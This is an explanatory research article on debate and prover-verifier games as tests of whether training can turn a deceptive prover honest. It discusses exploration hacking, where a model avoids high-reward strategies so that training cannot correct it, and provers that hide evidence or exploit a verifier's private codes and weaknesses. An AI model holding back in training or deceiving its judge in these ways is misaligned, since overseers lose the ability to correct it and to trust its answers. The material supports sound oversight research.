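# Toy games with a known honest equilibrium as tests of recovery from a deceptive start

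## What the test asks, and the ideas it needs

Debate and prover-verifier games are methods for training an AI system to give true answers when people cannot easily check them. Both put a strong model that is not yet trusted into a game with a weaker, trusted player, and both come with an argument that honesty is the best strategy. If the argument holds, training on the game's rewards should leave the model honest. But the argument is about where play should end, and a real model may start with a habit of deceiving. To study whether training can overcome that habit, researchers can use games small enough for a computer to work out both the honest solution and the best available lie.

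In one example, a prover sees a whole picture and a verifier can look at only one small patch of it. Some of the pictures contain a red cross. The prover can point to a patch or send a blank message, and earlier training has left it sending the blank message almost every time, whether or not there is a cross. An experimenter now rewards the prover whenever the verifier accepts that the picture has a cross, which the verifier does only after seeing one. The test is whether the prover starts pointing to the cross. It may not, because it receives rewards only for moves it actually makes, and it hardly ever points.

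### The games

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the first of these methods. Two debaters each answer a question, then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A judge then picks the winner. Whatever one debater gains the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

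Consultancy is the same task with one debater removed, so a single consultant argues for an answer and the judge decides without an opponent to point out the flaw. Researchers mostly use it as a baseline for debate, and debate has performed better. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that making consultants more persuasive lowered the judge's accuracy, while making debaters more persuasive raised it.

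A prover-verifier game also has one strong player, but it rewards the weak one too. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), the verifier earns reward by giving the right answer, and the prover earns it by getting the verifier to answer "yes", whatever the truth. The two share an interest when "yes" is correct but are opponents when it is wrong, so the verifier can rely on a message only as far as it can check it. Like the judge in debate, the verifier is the weaker, trusted player that decides which answer to accept.

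### Equilibrium in a game with four cells

Suppose 40 of every 100 pictures contain a cross. The prover can follow one of two policies, or rules for choosing moves. It can "show", pointing to the cross whenever there is one, or "hide", always sending the blank message. The verifier can "check", accepting only when the patch it looks at contains a cross, or "ignore" the prover and reject every picture. A verifier with no information would sensibly reject everything, because most pictures have no cross. The prover earns 1 for each acceptance, and the verifier earns 1 for each correct decision. The table gives average earnings per picture, with the prover's first.

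| | Verifier checks | Verifier ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Prover shows | 0.4, 1.0 | 0, 0.6 |
| Prover hides | 0, 0.6 | 0, 0.6 |

A best response is the strategy that does best against fixed strategies of the other players. The prover's best response to a verifier that checks is to show, since 0.4 is greater than 0. At an equilibrium, every player is playing a best response, so no player gains by changing only its own strategy. The cell where the prover shows and the verifier checks is an equilibrium. It is the honest equilibrium, meaning one in which the prover (in debate, the debater) supports the true answer.

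The opposite corner is also an equilibrium. If the verifier rejects everything, the prover gains nothing by pointing, and if the prover sends only blanks, the verifier gains nothing extra by checking. Game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium because the prover sends the same message whatever the truth, so the verifier learns nothing. Anil and colleagues describe the same trap in their more general game and call it a coordination problem, since neither player can establish a system of proof on its own.

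A deceptive start is a set of initial parameters under which the prover or debater usually supports false answers or hides the evidence that would settle the question. "Deceptive" describes the behaviour and does not imply intent. Recovery means moving from such a start to the honest equilibrium under the game's rewards alone. Training the prover on examples of honest pointing could also make it honest, but this does not count as recovery because an experimenter would learn nothing about the game from it.

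Whether a learner reaches the honest equilibrium can depend on where it starts. Let *s* be the probability that the prover points when there is a cross, and *c* the probability that the verifier checks. The prover's average earnings are then 0.4*sc* and the verifier's are 0.6 + 0.4*sc*. The prover's earnings rise at a rate of 0.4*c* as *s* increases, and the verifier's rise at a rate of 0.4*s* as *c* increases. If both probabilities start at one half, both players gain by moving towards honesty, and a learner that follows these slopes ends in the honest corner, where both probabilities are one. If both start at exactly zero, both slopes are zero, and the same learning rule in the same game leaves the players where they started.

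If the verifier is fixed to always check, so that *c* is 1, the incentive to point is at its full strength of 0.4, even for a prover that never points. But a prover that learns by trial and error has to discover that incentive from its own plays. If its starting honesty *p*<sub>0</sub>, the probability that the initial policy makes the honest move, is one in a thousand, it points in about 4 games out of every 10,000. With 1,000 games per training batch, roughly two batches in three then contain no rewarded move. Every move in those batches earns the same, so they give the prover no evidence that pointing is better.

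### Existence, convergence and recovery

People who say that debate or a prover-verifier game "leads to honesty" may be making any of these claims:

- Existence: the game has an honest equilibrium.
- Convergence: learning reaches that equilibrium.
- Recovery: learning reaches it from a deceptive start.

Whether an honest equilibrium exists depends on the game's rules and payoffs, and a proof can settle it. The claim has a weak form (some equilibrium is honest) and a strong form (all of them are), and the four-cell game satisfies only the weak one. Advocates of debate want the strong form. Irving and colleagues hope that both debaters try to tell the truth in every equilibrium, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) defines success to mean that, in every equilibrium, the answering debater answers almost all questions correctly.

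*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proves that every equilibrium is complete and sound in a game where the verifier commits to its strategy first. Complete means that a prover can get correct answers accepted, and sound means that no prover can get a wrong one accepted. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) shows that a faithful equilibrium still exists when the verifier makes mistakes, provided the errors stay under a bound and the expected penalty for deception still exceeds the gain. Neither result involves the starting policy.

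Convergence depends on the learning rule as well as the game. Irving and colleagues list it as a hope separate from honest equilibria, and they worry that debaters might learn honesty, forget how to defend themselves against dishonesty, and then lose to the next dishonest fluctuation. Anil and colleagues proved that gradient descent reaches the honest protocol in one small signalling game. Results with language models are less encouraging. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained agents on a debate protocol with honest incentives, and the agents settled into degenerate or uninformative play.

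The four-cell game shows that a convergence result for ordinary starts does not settle whether a prover recovers from a deceptive one. The theorem of Anil and colleagues goes somewhat further, covering any start in which every permitted message has a positive probability. A prover that hides 999 times in 1,000 meets that condition, as does one that hides 999,999 times in a million, but the theorem as stated gives no recovery time for either. An experimenter with a finite budget may be unable to tell very slow recovery from no recovery.

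*A Conceptual Framework for Reasoning about Exploration Hacking*, by Brown, Kirch and colleagues, explains in general terms why the start has this influence. For reinforcement learning to remove a behaviour directly, training must include situations where the behaviour can occur, the model must sometimes act differently in them, acting differently must change the reward, the reward must change the policy, and the change must carry over to other inputs. If any of these conditions fails, the behaviour can survive. For example, a model that always answers biology questions badly never earns a reward for a good answer. Brown, Kirch and colleagues stress that the conditions can also fail because of ordinary flaws in the training setup, without any scheming by the model. That is why a toy prover with a tiny *p*<sub>0</sub> is a fair test of at least part of the problem.

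### What the safety case for debate assumes

The recovery claim matters because at least one safety argument already relies on it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer might argue that an AI system is safe because of debate training. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting.) The system is a research agent inside an AI company, and the danger is that it sabotages research, for instance by producing false results. Honesty here means giving correct answers.

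The argument has four main claims: (1) training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game; (2) in any such equilibrium, the system errs in at most a small fraction of cases; (3) its error rate stays low during deployment; and (4) in this setting, a few errors cannot do unacceptable harm. Equilibrium here means that neither debater could raise its expected payoff by adopting a different policy across all debates. The bound on errors at equilibrium applies to the company's actual model only if the claim about training holds.

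Buhl and colleagues divide that claim further, in much the same way as above. They want a proof that a computationally feasible pair of models in equilibrium exists, evidence that training has settled, and grounds for believing that it has settled at the global equilibrium. As evidence of settling, they suggest diminishing returns from further training and outputs that look roughly reasonable. The bottom-left cell of the table shows why settling is not enough. A prover that always hides from a verifier that always checks has a constant reward of zero, even though changing one policy would give a reward of 0.4.

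The barrier they worry about most is exploration hacking, in which a model fails to explore strategies that would earn high reward, so that training does not reinforce them. Their example is a debater that never uses certain good counterarguments because it does not want humans to know about them. They admit that treating this as the main failure is "mostly a hunch", and they leave the evidence for it blank. They also call the lack of any robust guarantee against exploration hacking a major gap. As one check, they propose holding one debater fixed and training its opponent further. If the fixed debater's reward does not fall much, that is some evidence that it was not holding back.

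A toy game can test how long a rare honest move takes to become common once the rewards favour it, and under which conditions it never does. It cannot fully reproduce exploration hacking, because a prover with a handful of parameters does not know it is in training and cannot hold back on purpose. If recovery fails even in the toy game, strategic resistance is not needed to explain failure elsewhere. Success would show much less, because a capable model might deliberately keep its *p*<sub>0</sub> near zero.

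### Why small tasks

Toy games are useful because we can work out the best lie in them, which is harder than knowing the true answer. Language-model experiments also use questions with known answers, so knowing the answer would not by itself justify using toys. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found that human debaters helped judges reach high accuracy, but it concedes that stronger dishonest strategies might break debate at equilibrium and that its debaters may have missed them. Reading the transcripts would not settle this, because a reader would have to invent the missing lies and guess whether the judge would believe them. In the picture game, a program can try every patch on every picture without a cross. If the verifier rejects them all, no successful lie exists.

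Small tasks also let an experimenter compute the distance to equilibrium. A standard measure is exploitability, the amount a player could gain by switching to a best response, which is zero for every player at an equilibrium. In the bottom-left cell the prover's exploitability is 0.4 and the verifier's is 0. At the pooling equilibrium exploitability is also zero for both players, so an experimenter has to consider it together with how often the players get the answer right. Buhl and colleagues propose training an opponent for longer to see whether it finds a weakness. Computing exploitability is the exact version of this check, because it uses the strongest possible opponent.

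Nobody can search every policy open to a language model, and the convenient substitutes mislead. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) points out that the win rate in self-play can hold steady while both players are still changing their strategies. In *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*, Sarr (2026) used full enumeration to study a toy setting in which a policy and its judge learn from each other. Real quality levelled off after the first iteration, but the system's internal score kept rising, so anyone who saw only that score would have reported steady progress.

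### How much evidence there is

As of October 2026, no published study appears to take a toy game through the full cycle, from a deceptive start through training on the game's rewards to measured recovery. The 2018 digit debate involved no training back from a deceptive start, and Anil and colleagues trained their provers without first teaching them to hide anything. Other work uses a deceptive model but does not train it. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a language model argued for answers it had been told were wrong, and the verifier accepted 12 of 198 in one condition and 18 of 198 in another. Those figures measure how well a verifier resists a liar, not whether the liar would become honest with training.

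The closest work again uses language models. In the companion post to their framework, Brown, Kirch and colleagues fine-tuned models to defer to falsehoods or to answer wrongly, then trained them on debate rewards. In separate experiments, they found that weaker judges and longer debates slowed the return to correct answers.

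## Image debates over a few revealed pixels

In the picture game with the red cross, the verifier never misreads a patch, so the prover can hide the truth but cannot fake it. A liar has more opportunity to deceive in image debates, because the judge must name a handwritten digit or an item of clothing from a few visible pixels and often gets it wrong. The images are still small enough for a computer to search for the best play on both sides. An experiment from 2018 and a reworking of it from 2026 both ran this search, but their conclusions differ on what kind of judge makes the test fair.

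### The 2018 digit debate

Irving and colleagues built their game on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Both debaters see the whole digit, and the judge sees none of it at first. The game then runs as follows:

1. Each debater announces which digit the image shows. The experimenters assign one debater to tell the truth and the other to lie.
2. The debaters take turns revealing one pixel each, until the judge has four pixels in one version of the game or six in the other. They may reveal only nonzero pixels, which are the points with some ink on them.
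3. The judge, a small neural network, scores all ten digits on the revealed pixels. The debater whose digit has the higher score wins.

Neither debater can misstate a pixel's value. A liar can only choose true pixels that give a false impression.

Before the debates, the experimenters trained the judge on digits with a few randomly chosen nonzero pixels visible, then froze it. It named the right digit 48.2% of the time from four random pixels and 59.4% of the time from six.

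The debaters, by contrast, do not learn. Before each move, an algorithm called Monte Carlo tree search tries 10,000 continuations of the game, favouring moves that have done well so far and moves it has rarely tried. It follows each continuation to a finished set of pixels and runs the judge on them to determine who would win. It then plays the move it has tried most often. Because the search has access to the real judge and the real image, the debaters can test how the judge will react to any set of pixels. Irving and colleagues meant this to model debaters that make no errors of generalisation.

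In another version of the experiment, the liar does not have to name a digit in advance and wins whenever the judge's top choice among all ten digits is wrong. The table shows results averaged over games where the honest player moved first and games where the liar did.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, claims fixed in advance | Honest wins, claims not fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
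| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

For the games with fixed claims, the program tried all nine false digits on each image and counted a win for the liar if any succeeded. Because the search involves chance, a false digit could win by luck, and trying nine made this more likely, so the experimenters averaged three runs for each digit. Without the averaging, the honest player's win rates were slightly lower, at 83.8% and 87.7%.

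Moving second is an advantage, because the last player to reveal a pixel can respond to every earlier move. With four pixels and no fixed claims, the honest player won 68.4% of games when moving second, but only 51.0% when moving first. A recovery experiment should vary the order of play, or the benefit of moving last may look like a benefit of honesty.

The honest player wins more often than the judge identifies the image correctly from random pixels, which Irving and colleagues take as a sign that honesty has an advantage. But even with six pixels and fixed claims, the liar wins on 11.1% of the images. Within the limits of the search, lying is the best play on those images, so a debater that learned to play perfectly against this judge would still have a reason to lie.

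### Why fixing the claim hurts the liar

Fixing the claims raises the honest player's win rate by about 25 points with four pixels and 14 with six, even though the liar wins with the same sets of revealed pixels under both rules. The liar can still pick any of the nine false digits, and some false digit outscores the true one exactly when the true one is not the judge's top choice.

When the liar has to commit to a digit first, the honest player can choose pixels that rule out that digit. Suppose the image shows a 4 and the honest player has one pixel left to reveal. One pixel would rule out a 9, another would rule out a 7, and no pixel would rule out both. If the liar has already claimed a 9 or a 7, the honest player wins by revealing the pixel that rules out that digit. If the liar has not named a digit, it can wait for the reveal, claim whichever of the two is still possible, and win.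 Fixed claims therefore let the honest player use a separate answer for each of the nine possible lies, instead of needing a single line of play that answers them all.

The lies that still succeed in the debates are mostly claims that the digit is an 8 or a 9, whereas the judge's errors on random pixels are fairly scattered. A 5 is particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is probably a side effect of letting players reveal only nonzero pixels. An honest player could disprove an 8 by revealing a blank point where an 8 would have ink, but the rules forbid it.

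When the game is used to test recovery, a trained debater may keep labeling 5s as 8s because of the rules of evidence rather than a leftover habit of deception. The computed best play distinguishes these cases because it shows on which images the truth could have won.

Debaters can make up for some of the missing evidence by talking to the judge. Irving and colleagues also built a website where two people debate whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. The players can say what they like to the judge, but each may reveal only one pixel per game. If one player lies about a pixel's colour, the other can reveal that pixel and win, so an opponent who doesn't reveal it effectively concedes that the claim is true. The team found lying extremely difficult in informal play but did not run a formal experiment.

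### Does the opponent help?

The 2018 results show that a debate gives the judge better evidence than random pixels do, but not that the second debater is responsible. A single debater that chose its pixels well might help the judge just as much. The 2026 rework tests this by comparing debate with consultancy.

Each image is divided into 36 square cells, and the judge sees four of them. There are 58,905 possible selections, few enough for a program to score every one. The images come from MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). Each collection also appears in a "whitened" form, making six variants in all. Whitening gives every class the same average image and the same pairwise relations between pixels, so only subtler patterns distinguish the classes.

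The rework also drops the assigned roles. The answering debater commits to whichever class will get it the best result, whether or not that class is correct, and reveals cells to support it. Its opponent reveals cells to lower the judge's score for that class. In one version, the answering debater reveals two cells and then the opponent reveals two. In another, they take turns revealing one cell at a time. The program finds the exact best play by working backwards from every possible final set of cells, assuming each player picks its best option at every turn. A consultant chooses the class and the four cells that together get the highest score.

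Selection accuracy is how often the answering debater commits to the true class, and judge accuracy is how often the judge names that class. Selection accuracy is more important for a test of honesty because, when play is exact, it gives the share of images on which telling the truth is the answering debater's best move.

The experiment also uses quantilizers to vary how strong the players are. A quantilizer ranks the options as an ordinary optimiser would, but picks at random from the top part of the list instead of always taking the highest-ranked option. If it picks from the top tenth, no option can be more than ten times as likely as it would be if the player chose at random from all the options, which limits how much the player can rely on a rare and harmful one. The strongest player always takes the top option, and the weakest picks from all of them. Only the choice of cells is random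 in this way, and the player still commits to the class with the best expected score.

The table shows selection accuracy at the two extremes, against a judge trained on random cells and then frozen. In the debate figures, the players take turns revealing single cells. The last column gives the accuracy of a separate network that sees the whole image.

| Images | Weakest players | Strongest consultant | Strongest debaters | Whole image |
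|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% | 99.2% |
| MNIST, whitened | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% | 99.7% |
| FashionMNIST | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% | 90.5% |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% | 70.9% |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% | 69.6% |

As the consultant gets stronger, it tells the truth less often on all six variants, with drops ranging from 3.1 percentage points on ordinary MNIST to 22.8 on the whitened version. This is because a weak consultant cannot control which cells the judge will see, so it does best to claim the class the judge would believe on ordinary evidence, which is usually the true one. The strongest consultant needs only one misleading set of cells out of 58,905, so it claims a wrong class if any set makes the judge very confident of that class.

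Debaters of equal strength end close to where they started, from 4.0 points below the weakest players to 1.8 points above them. The opponent chooses half of the cells, so a claim that depends on one unusual set of four cells will usually fail. At full strength, debate beats consultancy by 4.8 to 22.9 points.

The first column of the table weakens this apparent win for debate. The weakest players select no evidence. In effect they average the judge's opinion over every possible set of cells, which gives the right answer on 93.5% of MNIST images, compared with 60.6% for the judge on a single random set. Debate never improves on that average by more than 2.9 points at any player strength. So the opponent mostly stops the answering debater from exploiting the judge's mistakes, and adds little information of its own. These results also suggest that a single set of random pixels, the comparison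 used in 2018, was easy to beat.

If each method runs at its own best strength, the gap in selection accuracy shrinks to between 0.4 and 2.9 points, and consultancy has the higher judge accuracy on four of the six variants. A stronger opponent improves selection accuracy by making the answering debater's claims more truthful, but it lowers judge accuracy because the revealed cells are harder to read when the opponent has chosen half of them to cause doubt.

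### Training the judge

The rework then repeats the comparison with judges that learn from the games. At each step, the players find their best play against the current judge, and the judge adjusts its parameters to give the true class a higher probability on the cells they revealed. Because the judge keeps changing, a full search at every step would take too long, so each method gets 1,296 evaluations per image. A consultant tries 1,296 random sets of cells, while a debater with one turn tries 36 pairs against 36 replies each.

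No form of debate meaningfully beats consultancy overall. In the more realistic version, where the judge can also see which class the answering debater has claimed, consultancy reaches a selection accuracy of 94.4% on MNIST, compared with 93.4% to 94.1% for debates with one turn per player. On whitened FashionMNIST, consultancy reaches 75.5% and the best debate 76.2%. Debates with alternating single cells do worse, at 88% to 89% on MNIST, and the experimenters have no clear explanation for this.

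These judges mostly learned to believe the claim, and their accuracy matches the answering debater's selection accuracy almost exactly. They also learned to mark down claims that the revealed cells contradict, so the debater cannot lie freely. But four cells are not enough to expose every lie, and on some images the debater makes a false claim because it still scores higher than the truth. Once the judge is as good as its design and evidence allow, further training does not remove these lies.

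The experimenters tested whether the judge used the contest between the debaters by training more judges on the same cells with shuffled labels, which hid who had revealed each cell. On MNIST, in games with one turn each, judges that could not see the claim scored 5.3 points lower with shuffled labels. Judges that could see the claim did no worse, because they could rely on the claim itself and gained little from knowing who had revealed each cell.

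The experimenters also let the players attach a one-bit symbol to each revealed cell, as a simple form of argument. The symbols had no meaning except what emerged in training. The players used them mainly to repeat the claim, which the judge could already see, and accuracy barely changed. This is weak evidence about debates in natural language, where words already have meanings and a debater can lay out some of the reasoning for the judge.

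### What the opponent should play for

The rework compares three rules for what the opponent has to claim. Under the asymmetric rule, the opponent claims nothing and only tries to lower the judge's score for the answering debater's class. This makes criticism easy, since the opponent can cast doubt on a good answer without having a better one.

The symmetric rule makes the opponent also commit to a class before the players reveal any cells. The payoff depends on the gap between the judge's scores for the two classes. This rule fails when the answering debater has a strong claim, even though it seems fairer. If the image shows a 7 and the answering debater says so, any other digit would probably lose, so the opponent also says 7. The gap between the two scores is then zero whatever the judge sees, and neither player has any reason to reveal useful cells.

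The last-commitment rule avoids this by making the opponent wait until all the cells are visible before naming its class. The opponent can agree with the answering debater, but will do so only if that debater's class is the one best supported by the revealed cells. The answering debater therefore needs evidence to get that agreement, and the opponent still has a reason to look for cells that favour a rival class.

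The effect is easy to see on MNIST when the judge cannot see the claims. These are the results with one turn per player:

| Rule | When the opponent names a class | Selection accuracy | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric | Never | 92.6% | 92.3% |
| Symmetric | Before the cells are visible | 93.8% | 58.4% |
| Last-commitment | After the cells are visible | 88.1% | 87.8% |

Under the symmetric rule, the answering debater is honest most often, yet the judge does no better than it would on random cells. Judged by selection accuracy alone, this rule would look like the best of the three. It also has a drawback for a recovery test, because when both players make the same claim, a debater would earn the same reward for hiding evidence as for revealing it. If a debater started out hiding evidence, training could not correct the habit in those games.

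In 2018 the experimenters made one player lie, so the players never agreed. But the debate method that Irving and colleagues propose lets both debaters argue for the same answer, so a toy game that follows the proposal has to handle agreement.

### Should the judge learn?

Irving and colleagues froze their judge because training it alongside the debaters would require someone to supply the true answer at the time of the game. Debate is meant to work without that, so training the judge this way would make the experiment a particularly bad test of debate.

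The argument for training the judge starts from the theory behind debate, which assumes that the judge is limited only in computing power. A judge that has only seen random pixels has another weakness, because it treats the pixels it sees as a random sample even though a player with a motive chose them. If debate beats consultancy with such a judge, the opponent may only be protecting the judge from a mistake that a better one would not make.

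The results support this second argument. On whitened FashionMNIST, the strongest consultant told the truth 50.6% of the time against the frozen judge and 75.5% of the time against a trained judge that could see its claim. In the corresponding asymmetric debate, with one turn each, the rate rose from 73.3% to 75.4%. Training the judge therefore made the consultant more honest by about as much as adding an opponent did. The trained judges also had a different network design and faced a sampled search instead of a complete one, but those differences are unlikely to explain a 25-point gain.

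The objection from 2018 still stands, however. The 2026 experimenters accept that a judge trained on the true answers is not a realistic model of human oversight. They use such a judge to find out why debate works when it does. Human judges will have some biases that no training removes, and an opponent could be valuable even if it only stops the other debater from exploiting them.

Recovery is easier to measure with a frozen judge. The rewards stay the same throughout training, so the experimenter can compute the best play once and compare the debater with it at any time. If the judge also learns, the best play changes with every update. One compromise would be to train the judge against strong players and freeze it before the deceptive debater starts training. The judge would then have learned that its evidence comes from players trying to win, and the best play would stay fixed while the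 debater trains.

The 2026 experimenters recommend checking, before any comparison, whether the best strategy in consultancy is deceptive. If a lone consultant already gets the highest reward by being honest, adding an opponent cannot show that debate makes honesty the best strategy. On ordinary MNIST, the strongest consultant lies on fewer than one image in ten, so an opponent has little to correct. Whitened FashionMNIST is a much better test because the strongest consultant lies on about half the images.

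### Searched players have no habits

In both experiments, a search program computes the debaters' moves anew for each image. The debaters have no parameters, so there is no starting honesty *p*<sub>0</sub> to set and no earlier training to overcome. An experimenter could force a debater to lie, as one did in 2018, but the debater would play the best move as soon as the constraint was removed. The experiments therefore identify good play but do not test convergence or recovery.

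Training the judge is also unusually stable because the debaters do not learn. In the rework, only the judge learns, and the debaters always respond perfectly to its current state. Training therefore consists of one network reducing one measure of error, which rules out the cycling that can occur when two learners keep adapting to each other. The experimenters report no trouble with stability. A recovery experiment with a trained judge would lose this protection, because the debater would be learning too.

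The search provides a target for each image. A debater that keeps lying has failed to recover only on images where the truth wins under best play, because on the others the game rewards lying. On whitened FashionMNIST with a frozen judge, the strongest debaters tell the truth on only 73.6% of images. A debater trained from a deceptive start that ended near that figure, and was honest on the images where the truth wins, would have learned the game as well as possible, even though it would fail a test that required honesty on every image.

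### Merlin-Arthur classifiers

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) does use learned players, in a related prover-verifier game with images and two provers. The verifier, Arthur, has to classify an image from a small part of it. Merlin, the cooperative prover, picks a part to lead Arthur to the right class, while Morgana, the deceiving prover, picks one to lead him to a wrong class. Arthur sees one part at a time, does not know which prover sent it, and may answer "Don't know!".

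Morgana is there to stop Merlin and Arthur from inventing a private code. Suppose the classes are "boat" and "island", and every image contains both sea and sky. Merlin could send a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. Arthur would soon learn the code and classify perfectly, although neither feature distinguishes boats from islands. Morgana can break this code by sending a patch of sky from a picture of a boat, which leads Arthur to answer "island". Arthur's best response is to stop trusting sea and sky, which forces Merlin to send parts of the image that do distinguish the classes.

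Merlin is trained to raise the probability that Arthur gives to the true class, and Morgana is trained to lower the combined probability of the true class and "Don't know!". Arthur learns from both, with more weight on resisting Morgana. The completeness error ε<sub>c</sub> is how often Merlin fails to get the right answer from Arthur, and the soundness error ε<sub>s</sub> is how often Morgana gets a wrong one. Each rate is taken from the class where it is highest.

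Wäldchen and colleagues prove that low error rates make Merlin's evidence informative. Their measure is precision. Take the part of an image that Merlin has chosen, find all the images that contain it, and ask what share of them belong to the same class. If the two classes are equally common and Morgana searches as well as Merlin, the average precision is at least

1 − ε<sub>c</sub> − κε<sub>s</sub> / (1 − ε<sub>c</sub> + κε<sub>s</sub>).

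With both errors at 5% and κ equal to 1, this guarantees a precision of 90%. The constant κ accounts for datasets like the following one, which has 14 pictures. In the first class, six pictures each show a different fish, and a seventh shows six different fruits. In the second class, six pictures each show a different one of those fruits, and a seventh shows all six fish. Merlin can show a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, and this fails on only two pictures. Yet each fish appears once in each class, so its precision is only 50%. Here κ is 6, and the formula guarantees no more than 36%. κ is hard to calculate for a real dataset, and Wäldchen and colleagues assume that it is small. In their tests on MNIST, the measured precision never fell below the bound based on that assumption.

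If Morgana is strong enough, the guarantee applies whenever someone measures the two error rates during training, even if the players have not reached an equilibrium. That makes it useful for an experiment whose players may never reach one.

One of their experiments gives Merlin a direct incentive to hide evidence. Using census data, they trained the players to identify men, but penalized Merlin for revealing a person's sex. Merlin could show Arthur one fact about each person. When Arthur had no training against Morgana, Merlin avoided the penalty by showing education for men and working hours for women, and Arthur learned to infer sex from which fact it saw. This code stopped working when they required a soundness of at least 90%. Under a moderate penalty, Merlin went back to showing the person's sex. Under a heavy one, it kept hiding it, and Arthur's accuracy fell to 45%, close to chance.

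This experiment comes closer to testing concealment under pressure than the others with images or evidence described so far. But it does not test recovery, because the penalty is a permanent part of Merlin's reward. The results show when hiding increases Merlin's reward, but not how long a habit of hiding would last once it was no longer rewarded.

The game with two provers also reveals a weakness in debate, where the judge sees evidence from both sides together. Wäldchen and colleagues construct a case where this lets Merlin and Arthur keep using a code. Each data point is a pair of neighbouring numbers, such as (3, 4), and each number appears once in each class, so no single number reveals the class. Merlin always shows the smaller number, and Arthur picks the largest pair that fits all the numbers shown. If Merlin shows 3, the candidates are (3, 4) and (3, 2), and Arthur correctly picks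 (3, 4). Morgana can add the 4, which confirms the answer, or repeat the 3, which changes nothing, so Arthur is always right. If Arthur had to judge each number separately, the best available strategy would leave both error rates at one third. A high score for the judge in a debate therefore does not prove that the evidence supports the answer.

Training was fairly stable in most versions of the digit experiments, with small variation across ten runs. It became less stable when Merlin could reveal only a few pixels, because no strategy is then both complete and sound, and the players drift between the two goals. Wäldchen and colleagues also had trouble when they used a neural network as Morgana. Once Arthur had become hard to fool, the network had no successful deceptions to learn from, and its training diverged. If Arthur later developed a new weakness, the network took a while to find it.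 They therefore tried replacing the network with an optimiser that searches each image from scratch, which finds such weaknesses at once. Because a Morgana network can miss weaknesses, a soundness score measured against one may be too high.

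## Search, graph and arithmetic tasks with a checkable proof

In some small search, graph and arithmetic tasks, the honest player can send a certificate, a message that settles the question once the verifier has checked it. In an image debate, by contrast, even the best evidence only makes one class more likely than another. Checking the certificate must be easier than finding the answer, or the verifier would not need a prover. If the verifier checks properly, the honest player can win on every input, so an experimenter does not have to work out which inputs favor lying. The best lie is also easier to identify, because a program can list or search the possible false certificates.

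### FindThePlus

Anil and colleagues built a visual search task called FindThePlus. Each picture is a 10 by 10 grid of red and blue cells containing a single 3 by 3 plus, which is blue in half the pictures and red in the other half. The prover sees the whole grid and argues that the plus is blue, whatever its real colour. The verifier sees only the parts of the grid that the prover's message directs it to.

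One sentence in the paper makes red the "yes" class, but the prover defends blue in both the figures and the description of what it learned, so the sentence is probably a mistake. Swapping the colours would not change the game.

The honest certificate is the position of the plus. A three-by-three pattern fits into the grid in 64 places, so if the prover had to name one of them, a program could find the best lie on a red picture by trying all 64 on the verifier. In the actual networks, the prover instead sends 32 numbers, which have no agreed meaning at the start. The verifier converts them into positions for four windows, each about half as wide as the picture, and a linear classifier decides from what the windows show. After training, the blue plus consistently appeared in the same spot in one window, which Anil and colleagues take as a sign that the prover was sending the plus's coordinates.

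When the plus is red, the trained prover sends the patch most likely to convince the verifier, and the verifier rejects it. The rules have the prover argue for the same answer on every picture, so it keeps trying to get that answer accepted even when it is false. The prover can be honest only by pointing to a blue plus when there is one, so a recovery experiment would have to measure honesty on those pictures alone.

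The experimenters also gave the prover a helpful start by training it for 100 steps before the game to classify the pictures itself, until it was right about 80% of the time. They continued this training during the game. They wanted the prover's first messages to be informative, so that the verifier would not learn to ignore them and leave the pair stuck in a pooling equilibrium. Anil and colleagues describe the pretraining as useful for speed and consistency but not essential. A recovery experiment would still have to leave it out, and a deceptive prover's first messages would push the verifier toward ignoring what the prover sends.

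### Searching for lies against a frozen verifier

A verifier that answers correctly during training may still be easy to fool. It may have learned to spot a "tell", some feature of the prover's messages that happens to accompany true or false claims, instead of checking the evidence. To test for this, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and attacked it in two ways. In one, they trained the prover for another 500 steps against the fixed verifier. In the other, they directly adjusted the 32 numbers in the prover's messages to raise the verifier's score for "yes". They also ran both attacks on a verifier that had trained with a cooperative prover, whose goal was always the correct answer.

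| Attack | Adversarial training: recall | Adversarial training: specificity | Cooperative training: recall | Cooperative training: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prover trained further | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Messages adjusted directly | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Recall is the share of blue pictures that the verifier accepts, and specificity is the share of red pictures that it rejects. The paper labels the second measure "precision" in its column headings but "specificity" in its caption. The zeros make sense only as specificity, because precision is the share of acceptances that are correct, and a verifier that accepted everything would have a precision of one half rather than zero.

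The verifier trained with a cooperative prover accepted every false claim, probably because the pair had settled on a private code like Merlin and Arthur's. A lying prover can exploit such a code by sending the message for "blue" every time. Against such a verifier, a prover that began by hiding the plus could reach full reward without ever pointing to one. An experimenter who watched only the reward would count this as recovery, so experimenters should attack the verifier before they try to retrain a deceptive prover.

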